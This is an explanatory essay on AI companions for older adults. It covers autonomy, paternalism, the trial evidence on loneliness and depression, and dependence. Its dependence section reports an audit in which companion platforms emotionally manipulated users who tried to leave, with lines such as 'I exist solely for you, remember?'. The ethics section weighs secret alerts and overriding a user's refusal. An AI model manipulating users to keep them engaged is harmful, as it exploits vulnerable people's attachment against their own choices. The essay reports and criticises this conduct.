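# Autonomy, paternalism and deception in AI assistants for older adults

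## What are these assistants, and what is the conflict between wishes and wellbeing?

AI assistants for older adults talk with their users, remind them of things, advise them or keep them company, usually at home. Some are robots, while others communicate by voice over the telephone or by text on a screen. Here, "assistant" means any AI system that talks with the user and helps or advises them. A "companion AI" is a robot, voice device or chatbot meant to give continuing company, with or without practical help. A "caregiver" is a relative, friend or paid worker who looks after the user.

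What users want from such a system is usually good for them, but it can also conflict with their wellbeing. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, asked one user for permission to tell her contact person after she repeatedly said she felt unwell. She went to the emergency room, where staff treated her for a urinary tract infection that had turned into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, tells this story in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, so it is a seller's anecdote. He added that the robot does nothing without the user's permission. If she had refused, it would presumably not have alerted anyone, even though she needed treatment.

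Suppose she had refused. A robot that keeps to Skuler's rule leaves her at home with sepsis. A robot that alerts the contact anyway may save her life, and she may never again mention a symptom to it. The company's code of ethics, which Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, reprint with a commentary, does not settle the matter. It calls the user's benefit "always paramount" and, in the same sentence, has the user's wishes "guide all interactions and decision making". (Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, Skuler among them.)

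### Four kinds of system

Robot animals are the simplest kind. PARO is a robot baby seal, and Joy for All is a range of robot cats and dogs. They move and make animal noises when someone strokes or speaks to them, but they cannot hold a conversation. Berlinger and colleagues describe them as a way to calm older adults with dementia without drugs, often in care homes. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, reserves the term "companion robot" for these machines but acknowledges that researchers use it inconsistently. The buyers are mostly care homes and families, who pay several thousand dollars for a PARO or a little over a hundred for a Joy for All cat. Neither robot sends anyone a record of the user, so who sees the data is rarely an issue. Newer models are spreading beyond dementia care. Under a health ministry pilot, South Jeolla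 Province in South Korea gave 100 AI robot dogs to older people living alone in rental housing, according to *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly* (김, 2026).

Talking companion robots do much more. ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp with a screen beside it, was designed for people who live alone and see few others. It starts conversations, keeps track of medicines, leads chair exercises, offers to set up calls with relatives and can notify a caregiver when the user feels ill. It cannot access the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to. Private customers pay $250 to enrol and $60 a month, according to AARP, but ageing agencies in several states, including New York, Florida and Michigan, lend the robot for free.

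Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, now pays for the ElliQ robot in Washington State. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) announced on 18 March that people receiving care at home under two programmes, Community First Choice and Roads to Community Living, could have the robot included in their care plans. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, Skuler called this the country's first full Medicaid reimbursement of a social robot, with no cap on the number of eligible participants. The company says ElliQ is in "thousands of homes" nationwide but does not say how many of its users are on Medicaid.

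Washington's programme selects people by their need for care much more than by age. Washington State DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)*, the manual its case managers work from, requires clients to need roughly the level of care provided by a nursing home or similar institution. Adults can qualify from 18, and people with developmental disabilities at any age. The manual's November 2025 edition also limits ordinary assistive technology to $550 a year and excludes nearly all subscriptions. The first year of ElliQ costs $970 at the retail price, which probably explains why the robot needed its own payment code. Other states are less open. *Post-COVID-19 Smart Device Specifications in U.S. Medicaid Section 1915(c) Waiver Coverage*, a conference abstract with at least one author affiliated with Intuition Robotics, notes that differences between states in who qualifies can keep older adults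 from getting smart devices at all.

The company behind ElliQ promises in its code to share data only with the user's explicit permission. With that permission, caregivers can use an app to follow how much the user engages with the robot, set goals and receive updates. Clinicians can also receive data, which according to Fierce Healthcare includes running estimates of how well the user manages everyday tasks, fall-risk assessments, detected changes in behaviour and an alert when a clinical assessment looks advisable. For clients with developmental disabilities, Washington State DSHS's *Policy 4.26 Assistive Technology* requires the case manager to explain any video, tracking and data storage before a device arrives, and the client may decline.

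Hyodol is a South Korean doll in the form of a seven-year-old grandchild. It prompts its owner to eat and take medicine, and it converses using ChatGPT and scripts that its makers wrote after years of field research. In an emergency, the owner can alert a guardian or local official by squeezing the doll's hand for more than three seconds, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. In 2021, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* reported that the doll also sent what it collected each day to the user's children and social workers.

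Estimates of how many Hyodols are in use differ widely. In June 2026, Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* reported the company's figure of about 14,500 nationwide, counting dolls that individuals own, governments rent out and nursing homes use. The same month, *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), a report for the newspaper Segye Ilbo, gave a figure of only about 500 dolls across 185 local governments. The larger figure is more believable, even though it comes from the seller, because 500 dolls would be fewer than three per government, and the company had already distributed about 3,000 to 50 governments by 2021.

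Older people get voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, mainly when they or their children buy a smart speaker. The assistants set reminders, play music, answer questions and place calls, and the company behind the speaker processes what the user says. Check-in calls require only a telephone. CLOVA CareCall, from the Korean internet company Naver, rings socially isolated people and chats with them while human operators monitor the calls. A public body orders and pays for the calls, and the service is meant to have someone listening in. In a 2023 study of CareCall, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues interviewed and observed 34 users, operators and developers.

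General chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known, make no special provision for older users. Anyone can use one, free or by subscription, for company, for advice on a rash or for help with a letter to the bank. The company that runs the chatbot holds the conversations, and according to Berlinger and colleagues, it is unresolved how much control users have over the sharing of their chat histories. They also point out that institutional ethics or governance committees seldom review products sold directly to the public, whereas the agencies that hosted ElliQ's pilots reviewed it first. There are no good figures on how much older adults use general chatbots, because long-running datasets on older adults and AI tools do not yet exist.

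The distinction between machines for people with dementia and machines for everyone else is already becoming less clear. Hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots and an AI voice with people who have Alzheimer's disease, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026).

### What autonomy covers

Autonomy means a person's ability and standing to run their own life by their own values. This definition is too broad to give a designer much guidance. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides autonomy into four dimensions, adapting a framework by the design scholar Miso Kim.

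Decision-making autonomy is the freedom to make informed choices without coercion. In one study An cites, low-income older adults would accept an assistant's advice on a medicine or a visit to the doctor if it told them that the advice rested on validated sources. Goal-oriented autonomy is the ability to use available resources for one's own ends, such as gathering financial facts for a retirement plan. Control autonomy is the sense of influence over one's surroundings, which depends on simple things like being able to silence exercise reminders or switch the device off. It also covers what the assistant tells other people. One older participant wanted assistants to "tell whoever that I'm a happy person", a reasonable wish, though the message would be a poor medical report. Social responsibility autonomy is the ability to manage one's own conduct among other people, such as deciding how much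 to talk to the machine and how much to the neighbours, or how to use it in a shared nursing-home lounge. An found no studies that address it explicitly.

This is a position paper, and An has yet to build the questionnaires that would measure the four dimensions. It is useful for showing that an assistant can serve one dimension at the expense of another. An gives the example of a search for health information. A modest assistant looks only where the user tells it to. A more active one picks the sources, summarizes them and suggests what to ask next, which saves the user effort but means the user decides less. Still, handing over a task need not mean giving up autonomy. An notes a feminist tradition of "relational" autonomy, which holds that people who direct others to carry out their decisions remain in charge of their lives.

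Respecting the refusal of the woman with sepsis would protect her decision-making autonomy that afternoon. But if she died or came home permanently weaker, she would lose some or all of her ability to pursue her own goals. So the robot cannot decide what to do by considering autonomy alone.

### Wellbeing and paternalism

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and it includes more than health and safety. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some say it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Others say it is getting what one wants, or would want if well informed. Still others say it is having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one wants them. The disagreement has practical consequences. Bang, a South Korean woman who went through severe depression after back surgery and has limited contact with her grown-up daughter, explained her attachment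 to her AI doll, a Hyodol, by saying "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt" (The Star, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). If wellbeing is pleasant experience, the doll is good for her. If it includes real friendship, which brings a risk of hurt, then a doll that gently pushed her towards other people might serve her better, even against her wishes. Whether such machines relieve loneliness is a separate, empirical question.

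Acting on that thought without her agreement would be paternalism. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for paternalism: the act or omission interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever acts does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

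An act is paternalistic only if it meets all three conditions, so several ordinary features of these assistants are not paternalistic. A medication reminder that the user switched on is not, because the user consented to it. The same is true of a goal that a daughter enters in ElliQ's caregiver app, as long as the robot proposes it to the user and promotes it only after the user agrees, which is how Berlinger and colleagues describe the procedure. A secret alert to the daughter, sent for the user's sake, meets all three conditions. If an insurer had the alert sent purely to save itself money, it would not be paternalistic, though it might well be worse.

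It is harder to say whether ElliQ's refusal to handle money is paternalistic. A company that declines to offer a service arguably interferes with nobody, but that argument is weaker when the user is housebound and has no other help. The same limit also applies to a retired accountant and to someone who can no longer follow a bank statement.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, the distinction that matters most for such cases. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or involuntary. If a father forgets that he has taken his blood-pressure tablets and is about to take a second dose, a son who stops him is a soft paternalist, because the father never chose to take a double dose. Hard paternalism also overrides informed and voluntary choices. The son would be a hard paternalist if he poured away his father's whisky even though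 his father knew the doctor advised against it and still preferred to drink.

Soft paternalism attracts far less opposition, and Feinberg doubted that it should be called paternalism. It also permits a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. For the woman who felt ill, that could justify a few more questions from the robot, or perhaps a call from a nurse, before anyone took her refusal as final, since sepsis commonly causes confusion. It could not justify overriding her once it was clear that she understood the danger. This approach therefore depends on judging her state of mind correctly, which a tabletop robot is poorly equipped to do.

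### From normal ageing to severe dementia

Roughly two-thirds of older Americans have no cognitive impairment. In a national study published in 2022, Jennifer Manly and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had dementia and a further 22 per cent had mild cognitive impairment. Normal ageing slows recall and makes it harder to remember names. Mild cognitive impairment is a greater decline, but people who have it can still live largely independently. Some go on to develop dementia, others stay the same, and some improve. Dementia is decline severe enough to interfere with daily life, and it usually gets worse.

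Clinicians often begin with a short test. The two most familiar are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). Both give a score out of 30 for tasks such as stating the date, recalling words and copying a figure. The usual score bands are as follows.

| Stage | Daily life | MMSE | MoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ageing | Independent, with occasional lapses | 24–30 | 26–30 |
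| Mild cognitive impairment | Largely independent; complex tasks take longer | Usually 24–30 | 18–25 |
| Mild dementia | Needs help with money, medicines or travel | 21–26 | No separate band |
| Moderate dementia | Needs daily help, for instance with dressing | 10–20 | 10–17 |
| Severe dementia | Needs help with nearly everything; little speech | Below 10 | Below 10 |

A healthy person, someone with mild cognitive impairment and someone with mild dementia can all score 25 on the MMSE. The MoCA is more sensitive to early decline, but its score bands are also approximate. When Ziad Nasreddine and colleagues introduced the test in 2005, their patients with mild Alzheimer's disease averaged about 16, which falls in the table's moderate range. Limited schooling, poor hearing, low mood and taking the test in a second language can all lower a score. Neither test measures whether a person understands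 a particular choice.

Age is an even worse guide. An reasonably lists slower information processing among the things that may undermine older people's ability to decide, but someone who needs longer to weigh a choice can still make it. An also lists ageism, and an assistant that treated every user over 75 as confused would be ageist.

A dementia diagnosis is a better guide than age to which decisions a person can make, but it is not enough. Dena Divelbiss, whom AARP interviewed, is 63 and has early-onset Alzheimer's disease. With ElliQ's reminders she takes ten medications, tracks her pain and chooses her audiobooks. She is younger than most people these assistants are designed for and has the diagnosis their designers worry about most, yet she makes many of her own decisions. Another person with the same diagnosis might be able to say who should visit and whether the robot should stay,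 but be unable to judge a loan. Capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, varies with the difficulty of the decision and sometimes with the time of day, so legal tests generally examine one decision at a time. People without dementia can also lose capacity, for example when they have an infection, and this may happen within a day.

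## Do companion robots and chatbots make older people less lonely or depressed?

People who defend a white lie, a nudge or a secret alert usually point to the good it does. For example, a daughter who lets her mother believe that a companion robot misses her may say the robot keeps her mother from being lonely. If the robot does nothing for loneliness, that defence fails without any need to weigh honesty against comfort, and if the robot helps only a little, the defence is weak.

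An older person who likes having a robot doesn't need a trial to justify it, any more than she would need one to justify having a radio. But anyone who chooses for her, overrules her or spends public money on the grounds that the robot will make her better off needs evidence that it will.

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have fewer relationships than they want, or when the ones they have aren't as good as they want. It differs from social isolation, which means having few contacts. Most researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions and gives a score from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. For depression, they mostly use the Geriatric Depression Scale, often in a short form scored out of 15.

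### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses, which each combine the results of several studies into one estimate, seem to disagree about loneliness. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found a mild to moderate improvement in loneliness. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found no statistically significant effect.

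| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 17, of several designs | 8, all randomised trials (611 people) |
| Participants | Older people without cognitive impairment | Older people, most of them with mild cognitive impairment or dementia |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | People with the system against a control group |
| Loneliness | Improved by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), 10 studies | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23), 3 trials |
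| Depression | Improved by 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60), 9 studies | −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02), 7 trials |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Satake and colleagues report improvements as positive numbers, while Gou and colleagues report them as negative numbers, meaning a fall in loneliness or depression. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. One standard deviation on the full UCLA scale is about 10 points, so an improvement of 0.35 is three or four points out of a possible 60.

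### What a before-and-after change contains

Satake and colleagues planned to compare people who had a robot or chatbot with people who did not, but they found too few usable comparisons. Instead, they took each group's average score before it received the robot or chatbot, subtracted the average score afterwards, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the changes. The result therefore includes the effects of anything else that happened to those people between the two questionnaires.

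Part of that is regression to the mean. Suppose a study admits only people who score above some level of loneliness. Some are always that lonely, but others are having a bad month, perhaps after a funeral or an illness, and on average they will feel better a month later whatever the researchers do. The group's average loneliness score then falls, and without a control group, that fall looks like an effect of the robot.

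Participants' expectations also affect the scores. Participants know they have received a robot, and often a friendly person has installed it and shown them how it works. They rate their own loneliness, so a hopeful or grateful person can lower their score just by answering more favourably. None of the 17 studies used assessors who did not know who had received the system. No study reported a worsening, but this is not very reassuring, because regression to the mean and expectation both push scores towards improvement.

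In a Tokyo trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited people aged 65 and over who lived alone, felt lonely and had no cognitive impairment. They randomly assigned 73 of them to spend four weeks with or without a small talking robot called BOCCO emo, and 68 finished. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale in the robot group and by 0.6 in the control group. A before-and-after study without a control group would have reported the full 3.7-point drop, whereas the controlled estimate was 3.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.9.

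Most of the improvement in that trial remained after comparison with the control group. But the control group received nothing, and its members knew this, so expectation could still account for part of the difference. The effect was also less than half the seven points that Murayama and Takase considered meaningful when they planned the trial. Depression did not improve significantly, and participants saw and telephoned other people no more often than before.

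The bigger difficulty is that people wrote BOCCO emo's replies. Participants left voice messages, and trained operators, on shift day and night, wrote sympathetic responses for the robot to speak. Some participants said having human operators made the conversations feel authentic. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably extend to automated robots, since users of those describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic. The trial is good evidence that lonely people benefit when someone answers them several times a day, but weaker evidence that they would benefit if software wrote the replies.

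Most of the studies that Satake and colleagues collected were much weaker than this one. A median of 18 people per study received a system, and of the 17 studies, the reviewers rated one as high quality and six as low. Depression scores dropped by an average of 1.3 points on the 15-point scale. An individual's score has to change by about 1.95 points before a clinician can be even modestly confident that the change is more than measurement noise. A smaller average change across a group can still be real, but Satake and colleagues call this one modest and add that the few controlled studies showed small differences between groups.

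*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a larger study, which followed 291 older people who lived alone and had AI smart speakers. The frequent users were less lonely after two months. The study has a related weakness, because people choose how much they talk to a speaker, and those whose mood is already improving may well talk more.

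### Why three trials settle so little

Gou and colleagues estimate a larger effect on loneliness than Satake and colleagues do, but their interval runs from a very large benefit to a very large harm. The number of participants explains only a small part of that width. Together, the three trials had 95 people in intervention groups and 95 in control groups, and a single trial of that size with the same average difference would have had an interval of roughly −0.96 to −0.38, which is clearly a benefit.

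The interval is wide mainly because the trials' results conflicted. The reviewers estimated that 89% of the variation in results came from real differences between the trials rather than chance. The analysis therefore has to estimate both the average effect and how much the effect varies between trials, and three trials provide very little information about that variation. Gou and colleagues used the Hartung–Knapp method, which allows for this by extending the interval 4.3 standard errors either side of the average when there are three trials, instead of the usual 1.96. The usual multiplier would have given an interval of about −1.54 to 0.20, which still includes zero.

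The trials also tested very different things. One tested Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, for two weeks with 33 residents of British care homes. Another gave 118 people with mild dementia in Taiwan a weekly group session with PARO, the robot seal. The third gave voice-assistant routines to 50 older Americans who lived alone and had chronic pain. According to Zhang and Qin, both groups in the American trial talked to the assistant twice a day, and only the content of the routines differed. That comparison therefore cannot show whether having an assistant is better than having none.

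The lack of a significant effect here does not show that there is no effect, because the interval also includes a very large benefit. Gou and colleagues suggest that machines might fail to relieve loneliness because they cannot reciprocate and do not bring back a dead husband or a lost circle of friends. Those are sensible conjectures, but the result does not establish the failure they are meant to explain.

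*AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies, six of which reported significant reductions in loneliness. A count like this gives a small uncontrolled study the same weight as a randomised trial.

### Is the effect on depression about company?

Gou and colleagues did find a benefit for depression. The effect size was −0.25, which means that the average person who received one of these systems ended up less depressed than about 60% of the control group (50% would mean no effect). The reviewers rated their certainty in this result as moderate.

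Much of that benefit may not come from companionship. Three of the seven trials tested programmes that exercise memory and thinking. In South Korea, a humanoid robot called Sil-bot led hour-long training sessions for people with mild cognitive impairment, and a small robot called PIO led similar training for people with dementia. The third trial, in Spain, was the largest of the seven, with 142 healthy older adults, and tested a computerised training application with no companion. The three trials included about six in ten of the people in the depression analysis.

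Gou and colleagues analysed the two kinds of programme separately. Those focused on cognitive training reduced depression by 0.40 (interval 0.19 to 0.62). Those meant mainly as company reduced it by 0.07, with an interval from a reduction of 0.47 to an increase of 0.33. Companion AI may still help with depression, but these trials have not shown that it does.

Five of the eight randomised trials, with 386 of the 611 participants, recruited people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. We can learn little from these trials about whether talking robots help older people with sound memories. The studies that Satake and colleagues pooled did include such people, but they lacked the control groups needed for a trustworthy answer.

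### New York's 95 per cent

The best-known figure in this field dates from August 2023, when the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and the manufacturer of ElliQ jointly announced that the robot had achieved "a 95% reduction in loneliness" among its users. Taken literally, that would mean loneliness had almost disappeared. In the Tokyo trial, participants who received a robot started at about 41 on a loneliness scale that begins at 20, and ended at about 37. A 95% reduction would have brought them down to about 21.

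Press reports described the number differently. Fortune (2023) wrote that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors*, a local news story, said in its headline that the robot cut loneliness by 95%, but in its text that 95% of participants felt less lonely. The figure is almost certainly a share of people, who may have felt much less lonely or only slightly less.

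*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports on a sample of 107 older adults who had had the robot for at least 30 days, in a programme that had reached more than 800. The paper describes no comparison group and no measurement of loneliness before the robot arrived.

The New York respondents probably answered the same question as those in a wider survey of ElliQ users, since some people belonged to both samples. The wider survey asked users whether they agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. ElliQ asked the questions itself, after at least a month in their homes, so some users may have answered favorably out of politeness.

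In the wider survey, 80% agreed, well short of 95%. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not. If all the non-respondents would have disagreed, the share would drop to about 50%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Neither number includes people who gave up on the robot within the first month.

Dor Skuler, the manufacturer's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), its lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, said that the company had mainly run the study itself and that a randomised trial should come next. Demaitre's article also mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none. An earlier survey, in Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022),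 provides even weaker evidence. It covered 40 users who chose to take part, and none disagreed that ElliQ made them feel less alone.

These surveys support only the claim that most people who keep an ElliQ for a month and answer questions about it like it and believe it helps them. An ageing agency has reason to care about that, but the surveys cannot show how far loneliness fell, or whether it would have fallen anyway with a weekly telephone call. The usage figures, at about 30 interactions a day, are firmer, but heavy use could reflect benefit, habit or dependence.

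### PARO in dementia care

PARO has a longer record of controlled trials, mostly in care homes, than any talking companion. In 2013 Hayley Robinson and colleagues reported an encouraging early trial in which care-home residents in New Zealand who spent time with the seal became less lonely than a control group, by about seven points on the UCLA loneliness scale. Murayama and Takase based their own target on that result.

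In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a much larger trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes so that residents in different groups would not share a lounge, and therefore a robot. Residents in one group spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. A second group spent the same time with a PARO whose robotic functions were switched off, which made it a plush toy. A third group received usual care.

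The plush toy made this trial unusually informative because it separated the effects of the robotics from those of a soft object and some regular attention. Residents looked at the working robot more than at the toy, and talked more. Video recordings showed somewhat more pleasure and less agitation with PARO than with usual care. However, the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire, and the robot did better than the toy only on engagement. The trial did not measure loneliness, which is hard to assess by questionnaire in people with severe dementia.

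Later trials have been smaller. In 2020, Lihui Pu and colleagues published a trial with 43 participants who had dementia and chronic pain. The PARO group spent 30 minutes with the robot five days a week. Observers saw fewer signs of pain in that group, but depression did not differ significantly. The Taiwanese trial of weekly group sessions followed in 2024. Gou and colleagues pooled both trials with others and found that companionship programmes had almost no measurable effect on depression.

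PARO may therefore be worth having in a care home because residents enjoy it and respond to it. There is little evidence to support using it as a treatment for depression, and a manager who wants calmer residents should probably try the plush toy first.

### Systems built on large language models

Nearly all of this evidence predates the systems older people can now talk to. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes new replies, while earlier robots mostly chose theirs from scripts. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used such a model. It compared ChatGPT with mindfulness practice, and the reviewers left it out of their pooled figures because it did not report the averages they needed.

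In a September 2026 review, Zhang and Qin found that most studies of language models were small and exploratory. In one study, 20 people aged 60 and over had three conversations with ChatGPT over two weeks. They generally found it engaging and supportive, but three conversations cannot show much about loneliness, which often lasts for years.

Controlled studies of other recent AI companions have had mixed results. In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the 30 who had an AI care robot than in the 30 who did not. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people living alone, users who felt that a dementia-prevention chatbot was socially present became more resilient in their relationships, but the effect on isolation was not significant. Zhang and Qin do not list either system among those that use generative AI. They also describe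 a study of Hyodol, the Korean doll, in which some groups of users became slightly less lonely and depressed, but these changes were not statistically significant.

*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) examined whether older people would accept a companion robot that used a language model, but did not test whether the robot reduced loneliness. In London, 17 older people tried the robot in focus groups, and in Osaka, eight patients with mild cognitive impairment lived with it for a week. Participants could see its value for lonely people, but they complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, and wanted to be able to control it. They also worried about privacy, who would be able to get a robot, and robots replacing human contact.

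Its designers then tried to fix the complaints. According to Zhang and Qin, a later version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model answered faster, and users found it easier to use and more natural to talk to, but their ratings of its companionship hardly changed. This is only one small study, but it gives reason not to assume that improving a chatbot's conversation will reduce loneliness to the same degree.

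Older people can also want to keep a robot after a long period of use without having measurably benefited from it. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve, but they enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of the five wanted to keep it. If a woman can make that decision, her enjoyment is a good reason to let her keep the robot, but it doesn't justify telling her family that the robot is treating her depression.

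Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, has called for trials of the products actually on sale, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*. None of the eight trials that Gou and colleagues pooled tested ElliQ or Hyodol, the two talking companions that public bodies have handed out in large numbers. Testing them once would not be enough, because ElliQ's software changes every three to four weeks, according to Broadbent and colleagues. An agency with more applicants than robots could still learn a good deal by assigning the robots by lottery and measuring loneliness in all applicants.

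## Do older users become dependent on a companion AI?

Some older people grow attached to a companion AI and miss it badly when it is gone. Nobody knows how many become dependent on one, because attachment alone is not dependence. Dependent users find it hard to cut back, and their reliance harms their skills, relationships or wellbeing. An 85-year-old woman who talks to her robot every morning and wants to keep it may be dependent, or she may simply enjoy it.

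Studies and news stories often don't distinguish between heavy use, emotional attachment, loss of skills through disuse, and displacement of human contact. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, one man may chat with his smart speaker for hours and hardly notice when it breaks, while another who only says goodnight to his would grieve for it.

### How researchers measure each one

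Heavy use is the easiest sign of dependence to measure because the software can log it, but a log cannot show whether the person could stop. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, people talked to a robot in their homes less often after the first week, and then their use levelled off. It seems that the novelty wore off and a routine formed.

Researchers measure attachment with questionnaires. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, who were adults in general, not older people specifically. Each week, the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Relationship-seeking AI made people more attached, even though its appeal declined over time. The researchers do not find this pattern worrying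 in itself, because excitement also fades in long human relationships while attachment deepens.

Some questionnaires barely distinguish attachment from ordinary use. One item in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reads "I regard this AI as my emotional companion." Anyone who uses a companion AI for its advertised purpose would probably agree.

Lost skills are the hardest to measure, and the evidence about them is mostly conjecture. In *From digital companionship to capability building*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that conversational AI could weaken older people's judgement if they hand too much thinking over to it, or strengthen their abilities if they use it to learn and plan. The paper is conceptual and has no data. A proper test would take the assistant away and check whether the user still remembered to take her tablets. It would also need a comparison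 group, because a person with dementia may lose that skill with or without an assistant.

*Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) offers one small piece of evidence against the idea that older users lose skills by relying on a companion robot. One participant used to get up and open her curtains when her robot told her to, and she was still doing so on her own two months after researchers took it away.

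Researchers can use the Lubben Social Network Scale to measure how much a companion AI displaces human contact. Its six questions cover how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can ask for help. Scores run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests a limited network. Researchers need to repeat the questions over time, because a single low score cannot show whether the AI displaced the person's friends or the person had already lost them before getting it.

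### When reliance is a reasonable aid

A woman relies heavily on her hearing aid if she wears it all day, panics when the battery dies and would refuse to give it up. She would report high distress on any questionnaire about being without it. But few people would call her harmfully dependent, because the aid lets her hear her family and takes away nothing she values.

A companion robot can work in the same way. Fortune interviewed Elicati, who wondered whether she "could have made it" through the months after the death of her husband of 65 years without her robot, ElliQ. When she fell in her TV room and called out, the robot rang her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. She relied on the robot a great deal, and at least on that day it brought people to her.

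Comparing a companion AI to a hearing aid fails when the product is designed to keep the user talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms. All five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people engaged for longer in a general adult sample.

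De Freitas suggests that such appeals exploit the wish to look after someone, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially open to them. The claim about older users is a plausible conjecture. The Hyodol doll's childlike form surely invites care. Enjoying a doll that seems to need looking after is harmless enough, but it would not be harmless if the doll pleaded with its owner not to go out.

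### The Guangzhou survey

The most direct evidence on older users comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026), a survey of 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. Recruiters approached people at six community health centres and in the surrounding neighbourhoods, so this was not a random sample of the city. Everyone lived in the community and could give consent and answer for themselves, so the survey provides little evidence about people with more advanced dementia.

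In the previous three months, 168 of the 427 people (39%) had used conversational AI for company, to share feelings or for reassurance. Most of them used Doubao, a general chatbot. The other 259 either did not use conversational AI or used it only for practical tasks.

Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with a three-question version of the UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9. They adjusted for factors including age, education, income, health, recent bereavement and confidence with smartphone apps. At the average level of human ties, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). The gap was widest among people with weaker networks.

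| Human ties (Lubben score) | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 (−1.93 to −1.29) |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 (−1.43 to −0.86) |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 (−1.04 to −0.31) |

Emotional dependence, by contrast, was associated with more loneliness. The 168 users rated four statements from 1 to 5, about relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it was unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and struggling to manage their emotions without it. Each extra point in a user's average rating was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher (0.49 to 1.01), after adjustment for human ties and frequency of use. Frequency of use had no clear association with loneliness, which is a good reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of dependence.

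These results are compatible, because users can be less lonely on average while the most dependent among them are lonelier. If the trend holds to the top of the scale, a user with the maximum dependence score would be about 1.7 points lonelier than one with an average score, which is more than the average gap between users and non-users.

The survey cannot show what causes what, because each person answered only once. Lonely people may rely on a chatbot more, relying on it may keep people from their friends, or depression may cause both loneliness and reliance. The apparent benefit is just as uncertain, because users had more education and more confidence with apps than non-users, and may also have differed in ways the survey did not record.

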